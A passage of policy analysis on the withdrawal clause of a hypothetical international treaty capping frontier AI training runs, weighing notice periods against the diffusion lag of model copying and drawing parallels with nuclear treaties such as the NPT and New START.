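The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would be free of the cap by the time that country could begin training. But an outsider that distils a leading model, or improves one with published weights, may not need a new data centre. The notice period should therefore also account for the diffusion lag.

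Suppose a member needs one month to notice the outsider's project and three months to train a better model once it is free to do so. To avoid falling behind, it can afford a notice period of at most

diffusion lag − 1 month − 3 months

With a lag of 12 months, that allows eight months' notice. With a lag of seven months, it allows three, so Finke's four months would be too long. With a lag of four months, giving any notice would make the member fall behind.

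The remaining countries want a longer notice period so that they have time to protect their own models, decide whether to continue without the departing country and persuade it to change its mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice period ended, although it withdrew again in 2003. If the remaining countries need at least two months, a seven-month lag allows a notice period of two to three months, but a four-month lag allows none that suits both sides.

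Members could avoid this conflict by agreeing on what to do if an outsider starts to catch up. They might raise the cap together temporarily, so that no member had to leave to keep pace. They could also revise the notice period whenever new measurements showed that the lag had changed. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

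Inspections should continue throughout the notice period, because a departing country has a strong incentive to prepare for training before it leaves. The agreement also has to prevent a country from leaving when inspectors are close to finding a violation. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a member involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly delay withdrawal until any open investigation was complete, with a deadline so that rivals couldn't keep a member from leaving by making repeated accusations.

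A notice period can't restrain a government determined to ignore it. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, accusing the United States of breaking it. In the case Finke considers, members have no technical means of stopping one another, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation. Fast copying makes leaving somewhat less attractive, because others could match the departing country's next model within months of gaining access to it. If that country kept the model secret and used it to speed up its own research, its advantage could last longer.
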